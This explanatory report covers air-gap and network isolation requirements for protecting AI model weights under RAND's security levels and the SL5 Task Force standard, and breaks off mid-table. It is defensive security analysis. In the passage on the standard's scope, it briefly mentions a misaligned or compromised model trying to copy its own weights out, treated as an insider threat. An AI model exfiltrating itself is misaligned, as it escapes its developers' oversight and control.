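# Network isolation requirements at the highest security levels for AI model weights

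## Who the highest security level is meant to stop

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which fill terabytes of storage for the largest models. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's permission or oversight. Since 2024, security researchers have published several frameworks that grade weight security by the attackers it should stop, from lone hobbyists to the most capable states. At the top grade, the weights should generally be kept on a network with no connection to the outside world.

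Anyone who builds or assesses such a site needs to know what it requires before they can say that a top state attacker would probably fail to steal the weights over a network. The answer depends partly on engineering and partly on what "top state attacker" and "probably" mean. RAND, the American research organisation that introduced the security levels, defined the first term much more precisely than the second.

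### Why a copy is enough

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives two reasons for concentrating on weights rather than on code or training data. One is that a thief who has the weights avoids the expense of data, research and training. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model's architecture, the structure it had before training, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. These are 2024 prices, but making a model costs so much more than misusing a stolen one that the exact figures hardly matter. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting research know-how, contrasts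 stolen weights, which work at once, with a stolen training method, which is useful only to a thief with the computers, data and engineers to apply it.

The other reason is that weights are easier to guard than most secrets. An engineer can memorize an architecture but not terabytes of numbers, and most people who use a model never need to read the full file. A defender can therefore keep the copies in a few places and monitor, or physically limit, how much data leaves them.

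An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and outside networks. The term is of little use unless the system's boundary is specified. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to a network that may join several distant facilities by encrypted links, so the gap surrounds the whole network rather than each building. An air gap does not close every route to the weights, because a bribed employee can bypass it and a tampered component can be delivered inside it. RAND warned that extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for weak defenses against another.

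### Five attackers, five levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the corresponding class. The table condenses RAND's definitions.

| Class and level | Attacker | People and time | Budget, up to | Starting position | What a system at this level does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | "Can likely thwart" them |
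| OC2, SL2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access | "Can likely thwart most" |
| OC3, SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; or an insider with few resources but significant access | "Can likely thwart" them |
| OC4, SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | "Can likely thwart most" |
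| OC5, SL5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades | "Could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" |

The classes describe operations rather than countries, so the same state can appear in two rows. RAND estimated that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations they care about most. A site's owner therefore has to ask whether its weights would be among a major power's few most wanted targets, not just whether a major power would like to have them.

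Each class also includes the capabilities of the classes below it. Insiders first appear in OC3, so a site built for OC5 must also withstand insiders, now backed by a state. RAND described the classes as thresholds along a continuum and gave the short titles only as examples of who might fall into each.

The last column matters most for anyone who wants to make a claim about a finished site. From SL1 to SL4 a conforming system can "likely" thwart its attacker. At SL5 the word disappears. What RAND put in its place is weaker: a plausible claim is one that an informed person would not dismiss out of hand, and that falls short of a probable one. The claim also covers only "most" top-priority operations, a limit that the definitions of SL2 and SL4 share, so some operations could succeed even if the claim is true. So a developer who has built everything on RAND's SL5 list cannot, on that ground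 alone, tell a government that a top state would probably fail. The definition supports a more modest statement, and the missing "probably" has to come from evidence about the particular site. (In its running text RAND also describes an SL5 system, more loosely, as "protected from" such operations, but it refers readers to the full definition.)

RAND drew up a benchmark for each level, listing the measures it estimated to be the minimum. It called the benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and expected them to need correction. In 2024 it wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since set out a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities that only run trained models, with one-way data links and formally verified components. Running such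 a facility is a narrower task than running a whole laboratory at SL5, and the design has not yet been tested against an attacker.

### How RAND arrived at the levels

RAND based the levels mainly on interviews with 32 experts: 14 senior staff of leading AI companies (eight of them in information security), four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, and two specialists in insider threats.

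With their help and a review of published work, RAND compiled 38 attack vectors (distinct ways of getting closer to the weights) in nine categories, which range from running unauthorised code to human intelligence (the recruitment or coercion of people). RAND included a vector if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that were not public. Outsiders cannot check that testimony, but leaving it out would have biased the list towards publicly known attacks. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

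The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20 percent chance of succeeding, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 percent. RAND used the scores to sort defences into levels, placing each measure against a given vector in the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on that vector. Six rows of RAND's table show how this works, and the last column gives the resulting level.

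| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defences start at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws for which a patch exists | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days (flaws the vendor has not yet found or fixed) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Digital access to air-gapped networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | SL3 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
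| Side-channel attacks (reading a computation from signals such as radio emissions) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

Military takeover is the only one of the 38 vectors that first scores above 1 at OC5. If the rule were applied mechanically, SL5 would add only defences against military takeover to SL4. Nearly everything else in the SL5 benchmark, including complete network isolation, came from repeated consultation about how measures interact and how many independent layers a defender needs in case some fail. RAND described the benchmarks as informed by further expert insight and not directly implied by the scores. The table therefore does not explain why RAND put complete isolation at SL5 and not lower.

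The scores are rounded expert judgements. RAND described them as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND set aside low estimates that known cases contradicted, but nobody attacked a test system to produce the scores.

The score of 4 for OC5 in the air-gap row means a 60 to 80 percent chance of success. RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with ordinary security, plus whatever specific defence the vector has to overcome, in this case an air gap. An attack counted as a success if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even if it did not reach them. The score is therefore a good reason not to rely on an air gap alone, but it does not estimate the risk at a site with every other SL5 measure in place.

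A score of 1 also leaves the attacker some chance of success. If that chance is the full 20 percent and five such operations run independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. RAND made the general point that many attempts raise the overall odds, and this is a serious concern against a state that can repeat its standard operations a hundred times a year.

The experts largely agreed about the weaker attackers and ordinary digital attacks, but their views diverged on OC4 and OC5, the part of the table an SL5 designer needs most. Side channels and large stocks of zero-days were among the most disputed vectors. The experts disagreed even more about defences. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough against every attacker, while others held that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Much of the cost of SL5 is wasted if the first group is right,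 and the level cannot deliver what its definition describes if the second is. RAND's levels fall somewhere between these two views, and averaging the experts' answers cannot show which group was closer to the truth.

RAND leaned towards thinking the scores might understate the threat. Capable states probably have methods that no outside expert knows about. They also reuse tools they have already paid for, so one more operation costs them far less than an estimate of its full price.

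### The SL5 standard and its attacker

RAND listed measures but produced no document that a builder could work from. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit, cross-industry effort founded in March 2025, set out to write one. It has a small core team and a technical track of about 100 people, including security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it was formed because current best practice at the leading AI companies does not reach SL5 and, on the present course, probably will not do so before AI systems can automate AI research. The Task Force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to.

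Version 0.1 of the standard appeared in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Many of its controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in, and an overlay fills them and adds guidance without replacing the original text. For example, one control calls for access vestibules (pairs of interlocking doors) at locations the organisation chooses. The overlay requires them at every entry and exit of a "Red Zone", the hardened area that must hold every system with network access to protected information. A company that already follows the catalogue can therefore see what SL5 would add.

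The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), in the web edition updated on 4 June, has 43 controls in 10 families. This first version covers only measures that can't be added quickly, such as buildings, hardware and a vetted workforce. Thiergart and colleagues state that many other controls are necessary, including most of those in existing high-security baselines, and they plan to build the complete overlay on the US Defense Department's Impact Level 6. A site could therefore satisfy all 43 controls and still fall well short of SL5.

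Thiergart and colleagues use a shortened version of RAND's OC5 as their attacker: an effort comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years on it with up to $1 billion and have state infrastructure behind them. The numbers match RAND's, but the short version omits the professions RAND named, among them human intelligence and physical operations, and the state resources it listed, such as legal cover and the interception of communication infrastructure. Omitting the professions does little harm, since Thiergart and colleagues list insiders and physical intrusion separately among the attack vectors. Interception deserves more attention from a designer, because their network may run between cities.

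The goal has changed more than the attacker has. Thiergart and colleagues describe SL5 as a posture that "could plausibly thwart top-priority operations". RAND's version had "be claimed to" and "most" in it. Without those words the same label stands for a stronger promise, although nothing in the new document supplies evidence for the difference. Anyone who reads that a site "meets SL5" should ask whose definition the speaker has in mind. (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have meanwhile renamed RAND's original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", so RAND's SL5 now also goes by the name WSL5.)

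The two documents also make different assumptions about how a company uses its model. RAND assumed that most models have to be available online to customers, and noted that this limits how far a company can isolate them. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a laboratory close to fully automated AI research, where a model earns more by doing research inside the company than by serving outside customers. This makes an air gap far more plausible, because a model with no outside users doesn't need an outside connection. That reasoning applies much less to a model that the company also sells.

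The standard covers more than RAND's report, which dealt only with the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. Thiergart and colleagues aim to protect "covered models", which are the models a company has itself designated as needing SL5, along with the models' inputs and outputs and the research and software that could help a rival build something comparable. They want all of this to stay secret, intact and available, so they count sabotage as a failure along with theft. They also treat a misaligned or compromised model that tries to copy itself out as a form of insider threat. They think many defences against states would also work against such a model, but version 0.1 contains no measures designed specifically for it.

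## Reading the isolation requirements in RAND's levels 3, 4 and 5

RAND's benchmarks are cumulative, so a site at SL5 must also meet the benchmarks for the four levels below it. An isolated network first appears at SL3, as one of three options. By SL5 it is the main rule, with an exception for models in production that is broader than it seems.

An appendix to RAND's report gives the detailed isolation requirements, and the overview tables in the main text leave some of them out. For weight storage at SL5, the table lists only a completely isolated network, but the appendix also allows a sealed device that can stay connected to customers. Someone who designed a site from the table alone would wrongly conclude that every copy of the weights needs an air gap.

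### An isolated network as one option at SL3

SL3 is the first level that has to stop insiders, and anyone who can read the weights file can copy it, so RAND wanted to prevent even authorised staff from reading it directly. Every way of working with any copy of the weights therefore has to meet at least one of three conditions, and a company can use different conditions for different kinds of work.

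A company can give staff a vetted interface, a small set of functions that its security team has reviewed and certified as hard to use to extract the weights. Customers would send text and get text back. Researchers who adjust the model would get two functions, one to run it forwards and one to send corrections (gradients) backwards through it. The reviewers have to consider repeated calls as well as single ones, because a function that returns one weight is harmless when called once but lets a script copy every weight in turn.

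Alternatively, staff can run any code on a secure server that releases very little data, for example less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year.

The isolated network suits work that fits neither arrangement. Engineers there can run any code and produce as much output as they like, as long as the network is not connected to any other, its USB ports, Bluetooth and other external connections do not work, and no storage or other electronic device enters or leaves the room. RAND called this promising for the most flexible work, though expensive and hard to scale. It depends on how little people can take out of the room in their memories or on paper, and RAND warned that keeping every digital device out might get harder over time.

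Many popular tools for debugging and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) normally give users the full weights, which breaks the SL3 rule. To keep using these tools, a lab has to run them on a capped server or in an isolated network.

RAND would let at most 50 people have direct access to the weights on an isolated network, 100 run their own code on a server with capped output, and 20 copy the weights. It did not explain how it chose these numbers. Some of its experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a sharp cut was unnecessary or unworkable. The limit of 50 therefore looks like a compromise.

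RAND's useful instructions on how to isolate the network are under "Weight Storage". RAND refers readers to the "Hardware" part of its SL4 list, a few pages later, but that part covers auditing the code in devices and checking them for compromise, not isolation.

### Separate but still connected at SL4

Isolation becomes compulsory at SL4, but it is less strict than at SL3, where it means an air gap. RAND requires companies to keep every copy of the weights in a "protected setup" that is physically separate from the outside world but may have connections to it, provided the company defines and manages each one. A company that describes its weights as isolated could therefore mean either arrangement.

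A protected setup can be as small as one server or as large as a data centre, and its size determines where the restrictions apply. For a whole data centre, they apply to every link between the building and anything outside it, including the company's own offices. RAND suspected that no standard cloud service could meet these conditions, though a custom one might. It ruled out any cloud arrangement that doesn't give the company at least a separate room for its machines.

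At SL4, hardware such as a low-bandwidth cable must limit how fast data can leave over the remaining connections, and the total over a year must stay below a small share of the weights' size (the report's example is 5 percent). This cap covers all continuous outgoing connections, including those that carry answers to customers, whereas the cap at SL3 applies only to staff who run their own code on a server.

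Each external connection must also pass through specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary code. RAND suggested FPGAs (chips whose circuits the owner configures) or, for interfaces that rarely change, ASICs (chips built for one task). The hardware should accept only simple requests to run the model or, if necessary, to train or fine-tune it. This appears to rule out the SL3 arrangement in which staff upload their own code to a capped server, at least from outside the protected setup, though RAND did not comment on the conflict.

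Inside the setup, the company removes cameras, speakers, audio boards, Wi-Fi modules and antennas from its machines so that these parts can't be used to communicate. It also removes the USB ports or fills them with epoxy. Nobody may bring a phone, laptop or USB stick near the machines. Guards and digital systems cover every entrance, so that even two people acting together can't get in without someone else's approval. RAND explained that at this level it no longer trusted software assurances or general-purpose hardware at points critical to security.

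### Two places for the weights at SL5

At SL5, every copy of the weights must be either in a completely isolated network or inside a device modelled on the hardware security module (HSM). An ordinary HSM is a tamper-resistant box that holds encryption keys and uses them without releasing them. RAND's version would hold the weights, run the model and accept limited fine-tuning, and its hardware would prevent it from outputting the weights. The device would sit in a protected setup like the one at SL4, so it could keep its outside connections.

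Which copies go where depends on what the company does with them. RAND considered five environments:

- training
- research on the trained model, such as fine-tuning
- internal deployment, for the company's own use
- public deployment through an API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests
- on-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model itself

RAND expected training, and at least the research that needs direct access to the weights, to take place in the isolated network. It expected all three kinds of deployment to use the HSM-like devices. Its summary says the weights stay completely isolated "except for production use". The appendix counts internal deployment as production, though a reader of the summary could easily take the word to mean sales. The exception therefore covers three of the five environments and probably most copies of the weights,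 because serving many users takes many copies. RAND said these expectations might change with need. The firm requirement is that each copy be in either the isolated network or one of the HSM-like devices.

Unlike RAND, Thiergart and colleagues require the air-gapped network to contain internal deployment as well as training. A lab whose employees query the model from ordinary office computers would violate this newer standard, even though it could in principle satisfy RAND's SL5 if the devices existed.

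RAND thought the production exception made the weights more secure. It judged the HSM-like device far more robust than anything else in its report, because no person or group could reach the weights except through a few fixed operations. In an isolated network, by contrast, up to 50 people can run any code on the raw weights, and guards and searches have to stop them from carrying the results away. On this view, the sealed device is better whenever its fixed operations are enough, and the air gap is best for work that needs open access.

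RAND based its confidence on an analogy with root certificate authorities, the organisations whose keys underpin identity checks on the web, which have long kept those keys in sealed hardware. But such a key is tiny and is used for one simple operation, whereas a large model fills terabytes and runs on many chips that must exchange data quickly. RAND itself noted that designers would have to decide how chips share weights during training and whether one device may copy its weights to another, and would have to stop users from reconstructing the weights from answers and gradients. It knew of no existing implementation. Yet in the main part of the report, RAND wrote that for SL5 it had avoided measures that need novel research or whose feasibility is unknown, which is hard to reconcile with these problems.

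### The hardware that production would need

SecurityWeek, a trade news site, reported in 2024 that the measures RAND wanted, including this hardware, could take five years to implement. Two years later, the main gaps remained. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators (specialised chips that run AI models) depend on a protected area of the host computer's processor to isolate their memory and check their code. An attacker who defeats the host's protection therefore also threatens the accelerator. The vendors' threat models also exclude physical attacks, a weakness RAND noted in 2024.

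Current chips have no defence against what Thiergart and colleagues call composition attacks, in which someone combines individually authorised operations to leak data. RAND had the same concern when it asked that no realistic number of fine-tuning and inference requests be enough to extract the weights. Thiergart and colleagues see two promising approaches. One is Ascend-CC, a research design in which the owner doesn't have to trust the host processor. The other is for a lab to restrict its chips to a small set of operations that it has verified don't leak data, singly or in combination. The lab wouldn't have to wait for a vendor, but its own software would be more complicated. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a further step that so far exists only on paper.

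RAND's specification for the device calls for a tamperproof enclosure that conforms to "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic equipment. This requirement cannot be met as written, because the standard, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (Cooper and Schaffer, 2019), has only four levels. RAND may have meant level 4, the highest. It also warned that conforming to the standard might not be enough and recommended asking national security agencies for specialised guidance, so a designer would have to consult them in any case.

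### What "completely isolated" leaves open

RAND specified the removal of data from the isolated network in some detail, and most other aspects of the network briefly. The table separates the requirements that a builder could act on as written from the details the builder would have to decide.

| SL5 measure | Specified | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Completely isolated network | Several people must approve anything that leaves. It leaves rarely, on encrypted media at least 100 times too small for the full weights, and within a monthly limit of 50 GB | Where the network ends, whether it may join several sites, and how data and software get in |
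| Limits on external connections | Only "production-critical uses" qualify. People do all other work on site, in person | What counts as critical, who decides, and what kind of link is acceptable |
| Communications disabled in hardware | Staff physically remove or disable the parts. A software setting is not enough | The full list of parts, since the report gives only examples |
| Supervised access | Nobody works with the system alone. Several armed guards are always present, and staff inspect devices frequently, for example weekly | How many people must be present, and how to prevent them from colluding |
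| Protection equivalent to Top Secret/SCI | The rule covers any system that contains the weights or has access to them. Government accreditation is unnecessary | Most of the content, which companies have to obtain from government bodies |
| Security above availability | Staff never break a security policy to restore service | Very little |
| Eight independent layers | Each layer should hold even if all the others fail | What counts as a layer, and which eight to use |

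The row on external connections is contradictory, because a completely isolated network has no external connections to approve, yet RAND allowed some for production-critical uses. RAND may have meant a temporary arrangement for companies that must serve a model before the HSM-like devices exist, or a link between the isolated network and the production site, but the report is unclear on this.

The phrase is probably best read as allowing no permanent link. Several people must approve each removal of data, and RAND expected removals to be rare, so a live connection that serves customers all day could not comply. The rule on availability supports the same reading. As an example of what staff must never do, RAND gives plugging an external device into the isolated network to fix a critical production fault. If that emergency does not justify a connection, a company would struggle to justify a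 permanent one by calling it production-critical.

Top Secret/SCI is the American label for intelligence material that only people with a Top Secret clearance and approval for a particular compartment may see. RAND's benchmark calls for equivalent protection but doesn't reproduce the large body of government rules this involves. RAND pointed to the published technical specifications for building secure rooms and advised companies to ask the relevant agencies for the rest, so a company can't learn everything the requirement involves from the benchmark alone.

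### Counting independent layers

RAND requires two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It defines independence only at SL3, where a layer is independent if the company believes it would remain secure even after an attacker had completely undermined all the others. RAND says the number rises because attackers at higher levels have more zero-days and unexpected methods, but it does not explain why SL5 needs eight layers rather than, say, six.

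Suppose an attacker has a 60 percent chance of breaking each layer of security. If the layers are independent, the chance of breaking them all is 36 percent (0.6²) with two layers, about 13 percent with four, and under 2 percent with eight. But if one administrator controls four of the eight, a single bribe removes those four and raises the chance to about 13 percent. The number of layers is therefore weak evidence of security until the company has shown that no one person, supplier or software flaw can defeat several of them.

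"Remain secure" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the layer keeps doing its own job. An air gap meets that standard, because it still blocks remote attackers after someone has picked the lock on the door. It could also mean that the layer protects the weights by itself after the other seven have failed. An air gap doesn't meet that standard, because an employee can carry the weights out on a disk. A company could satisfy the first reading with eight modest obstacles of different kinds, but it is hard to think of eight measures that would satisfy the second.

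RAND was firmer about how to judge the layers. Reviewers must test each one separately, and if any fails, the company must treat the security of the whole system as having failed. This rule stops a company from excusing a broken layer by pointing to the seven that held, but it doesn't help the company decide what counts as a layer.

### One model and its copies

Suppose a lab trains a model whose weights fill two terabytes. It then fine-tunes the model, uses it internally and sells access to it.

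The training copy belongs in the completely isolated network. Staff must access it in person and never alone, and the SL3 limit of 50 people with direct access still applies, though it is unclear whether that limit is for each network or the whole company. With weights of this size, each disc or other device that carries data out can hold at most 20 gigabytes. RAND does not explain how the training data get in. Its SL5 network rules cover only what leaves, and SL4 bans even USB sticks from the area, so a lab that brings in data on disks needs an exception the report does not provide. RAND's rules for weights also do not cover what staff know about the training method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat that separately, and they think keeping such knowledge from the most capable states could require its own isolated facilities, as well as restrictions on travel and remote work.

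The lab could make the fine-tuned copy inside an HSM-like device if the fine-tuning is routine. The device's hardware would fix the permitted methods in advance, so researchers who need to examine the weights or invent new training methods have to work in the isolated network. RAND lets the weights leave that network only inside such a device, which cannot release them. Read literally, the rules would let researchers at a different site from the one that trained the model run and fine-tune it, but not examine its weights. The lab avoids this problem only if a single isolated network may join both sites, which RAND also leaves unresolved.

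For its own staff's copy, the lab would load the weights into devices inside the isolated network and then carry the devices to a protected setup elsewhere. Employees could then query the model from their desks. The Top Secret/SCI rule probably wouldn't apply to their computers, because RAND distinguishes access to the weights from merely running the model. If one device may not copy weights to another, staff would have to load every device inside the isolated network for each new version, and the report contains no rule on whether a device that has been outside may come back in. The lab could instead keep this copy in the isolated network and have employees work there, as Thiergart and colleagues would require. Several people would then have to approve any code or analysis an employee wanted to take out. RAND gave no guidance on a model that does research by itself and needs to run experiments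 in the training network.

The copy that serves paying customers has the most detailed requirements, and no available product meets them. It needs the same sealed device in a protected setup, plus special hardware that adds noise and delays to the external connection so that customers cannot learn about the weights from small differences in responses. The time a computation takes must not depend on the weights' values. SL4's yearly cap on output still applies, with no exception for popular services. Even a perfect device would not stop a customer from training an imitation on the model's answers, so the lab has to monitor queries and block those that look like an attempt to do this.

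If the lab also lets a customer run the model on the customer's own premises, the requirements conflict. RAND lists this as one use for the HSM-like device, but its SL4 rules never allow third parties into the protected setup, and here a third party owns the building. The lab would have to station its own guards there or persuade an assessor that the protected setup consists only of the sealed device. The report would allow a single device to be a protected setup, but it doesn't explain how the rules on armed guards, inspections and supervised access would work in the customer's building.

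## Deciding whether an air gap is necessary

An isolated network costs a lot and slows research, so whoever has to pay for one will ask whether something cheaper would do. RAND's case for isolation is spread across its report, with the evidence about attackers in an appendix and the central claim in a note beside the SL5 table. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. The most capable states hold many zero-days and know methods of attack that defenders don't.
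2. A system connected to the outside world runs software that outsiders can reach, so these flaws and methods can be used on it.
3. Off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice cannot close that exposure.
4. Therefore, a developer who wants to stop the top states must take the weights off the network, apart from the copies in production.

The premises are plausible, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow. The premises support the narrower claim that people who need to run arbitrary code on the raw weights should, for now, do so on an isolated network. They don't show that isolation will always be needed or that it is enough.

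### How many secret flaws a state holds

Anyone with enough money can buy zero-days. RAND reported prices between $10,000 and $2.5 million, depending on the platform, and one marketplace claims to have received more than 15,000 submissions in eight years. An OC5 operation could buy 40 zero-days at the top price with a tenth of its $1 billion budget.

States also find their own zero-days, and these tend to stay secret for longer. Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), which RAND cites, put the median time between an exploit developer finding a flaw and an outsider finding it at five years. A state team that found only ten flaws a year would have 50 after five years, and more than half would probably still be secret. This ignores flaws that a vendor removes by accident in an update. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, has recorded an average of 30 a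 year used in real attacks since 2014, and that count excludes attacks nobody noticed.

Some states may not need to search for zero-days or buy them. Chinese law requires people who find a zero-day to tell the state before they tell the company whose product it affects, and RAND cited reports that the government uses this information in attacks. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for use. RAND listed this kind of supply as a separate attack vector, "direct access to zero-days at scale", and scored it 1 for OC1 and OC2, 2 for OC3, 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. The 5 means the experts thought a top-priority state operation had a better than 80 percent chance of using it successfully.

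The number of zero-days an attacker has matters because defenders rely on layers. RAND argued that software monitoring and a modest number of layers can stop an attacker who has 2 zero-days but not one who has 50. Suppose an attacker has to break three different products in a row, and each zero-day has a 5 percent chance of working on any given product. With two zero-days, the attacker has about a 10 percent chance of breaking each product and less than a 0.1 percent chance of breaking all three. With 50, those chances are 92 percent and 79 percent. The 5 percent is invented and real products share flaws, but the change from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding doesn't depend much on the exact figure.

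The evidence for unknown methods is historical. Differential cryptanalysis, a powerful technique for breaking ciphers, became public in the late 1980s, but IBM had discovered it by 1974, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) already knew about it then. RAND gave several such cases and inferred that capable states have secret methods today. That inference is reasonable, but a designer can't learn from past cases how many secret methods exist now or whether any of them would work against a particular site. The first premise is therefore well supported as a claim that these stocks exist but much less so as a claim about their size, which the experts also disagreed about.

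AI may be changing how many zero-days attackers can stockpile. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, reported that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel, the core of a very widely used operating system. She said people had considered this a relatively high bar for a model. Models have become far more capable since then. If they make zero-days cheap to obtain, criminal groups could stockpile as many as RAND's experts expected only states to have, and the case for isolation would apply well below SL5.

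Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own software, and a lab can use its newest model for this before anyone outside has access to it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo, who is also the first-named author of RAND's report, nevertheless expected attackers to benefit first, because they can use a new tool at once. Defenders often have to evaluate it, get approval and coordinate before they deploy anything on a critical system. The advantage could later shift to defenders, particularly for a small, stable piece of software that they can search exhaustively. In the next few years, AI-found flaws probably strengthen the first premise. Over a longer period they might weaken it, because a large stock of exploits is less of a threat to a system once defenders have removed most of its flaws.

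### What a connection exposes

A zero-day is useful to a remote attacker only if it affects software the attacker can reach. RAND quoted the security researcher Mark Dowd on persistent attackers: "the attack surface is the vulnerability. Finding a bug there is just a detail." The attack surface is everything in a system that an outsider can interact with, and Dowd meant that a patient attacker will eventually find a flaw somewhere in it.

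Even software that many experts examine can contain many serious flaws. RAND counted 21 high-severity flaws in nine years in OpenSSL, a leading program for encrypting internet traffic. The products that companies buy to protect a connection are vulnerable too. Attackers have used flaws in Fortinet's remote-access products to enter private networks within days of a patch becoming available, so a developer who adds such a product to a network also gives attackers more software to target.

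AI software is probably less secure than other software. The standard tools for training and running models are very flexible and depend on large amounts of other code, and RAND judged that they were unlikely to be secure. LeftoverLocals, a flaw made public in January 2024, let one program read data that another had left in a graphics chip's memory, possibly including parts of a model's weights. On RAND's scale, finding existing flaws in machine-learning software scored 4 for criminal groups and for standard state operations, and 5 for OC5.

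So the second premise is true of connected systems in general, but to very different degrees. A researcher's remote login can expose an operating system, a file system and dozens of programs, while a link that carries only short text requests, through a chip that cannot run arbitrary code, exposes very little. RAND relied on this difference when it allowed connections at SL4.

### What standard products can do about it

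The argument for an air gap rests mainly on RAND's claim that it was "not currently feasible to defend an internet-connected system" against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf solutions and standard industry principles. The claim is limited to those standard defenses, and RAND presented it as a belief rather than a finding.

The best evidence for the case for an air gap is that past victims of attacks include organizations with every reason to be careful, such as US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft. Attackers also used four zero-days to spy on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security software company. At SL3, RAND would have companies install critical updates on production systems within a week, but fast patching doesn't protect against zero-days because there is no update to install.

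These cases show that some well-defended organisations failed, but they don't prove that every combination of standard products fails. Such a list would omit a company that kept a state out for ten years, and also one that a state stole from without anyone noticing. Several of the cases also involve phones or office networks, which are easier to attack than a hardened group of servers. Still, the claim only concerns what was available in 2024, and RAND's report contains no evidence that standard products work against a top state. A developer who wanted to rely on them would need some.

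### The missing step

If all three premises are true, a developer can't stop a top state attacker with a connected system built from standard products. The developer still might not have to disconnect, because a connected system could use something other than standard products.

Even at SL5, RAND would let production copies of the weights answer customers' requests from inside sealed devices, which it considered safer than the isolated network. So RAND can't have believed that disconnection was the only way to stop the most capable states. Its reason for isolating the copies used in training and research must be some feature of that work that production doesn't share.

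Whether an air gap is necessary depends on how much freedom users need. Hardware can restrict a customer to the one fixed operation they need, but a researcher may need to run code that nobody anticipated. Nevo similarly recommends vetted interfaces and data-rate limits for ordinary access to sensitive material, and air-gapped networks "for the most flexible types of access".

The conclusion should therefore be narrower. *At present, a developer that wants to stop the most capable state attackers should let people run arbitrary code on the raw weights only on an isolated network.* This still covers most of what a frontier lab does before it releases a model. But the need for isolation then depends on how people work, which a lab can change, as well as on what attackers can do.

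Whether an air gap is necessary also depends on which security outcomes the developer wants. RAND said that its levels do not by themselves imply what security outcomes anyone needs. Its later report on research know-how described the framework as a way to answer a conditional question about what it would probably take to secure something against a given adversary. A lab that has decided not to defend against OC5 can stay connected without contradicting RAND, but it can't claim SL5.

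### Whether better hardware could replace disconnection

The main alternative to an air gap is confidential computing, in which a chip protects data even while processing it. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was an important next step and that developers could use it in the near term, although it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. If the hardware becomes good enough, a lab might keep its network connections and rely on the chip to protect the weights.

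Protected hardware could replace disconnection for some tasks but not others. RAND asked that the protected part of the chip run only code specified and audited in advance. Without that rule, a researcher, or an attacker using the researcher's account, could run a program that prints out the weights. But the rule also makes researchers wait for approval of every new experiment. A lab can therefore use hardware in place of disconnection only to the extent that it is willing to give up flexible access and change how its researchers work.

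Before the hardware exists, a lab could list the tasks for which its staff use the raw weights and work out how many would fit a fixed set of operations. Each task that fits weakens the case for an isolated network, or at least supports making it smaller. If nearly all of them fit, the air gap may eventually protect only a few dozen people's work.

### Why isolation is not enough

An air gap blocks remote attacks on the weights but not other ways of stealing them. The scores below come from RAND's table, and the last column is a judgement about what an air gap alone would do.

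| Attack vector | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Effect of an air gap alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 4 | 5 | 5 | Blocks their use from a distance |
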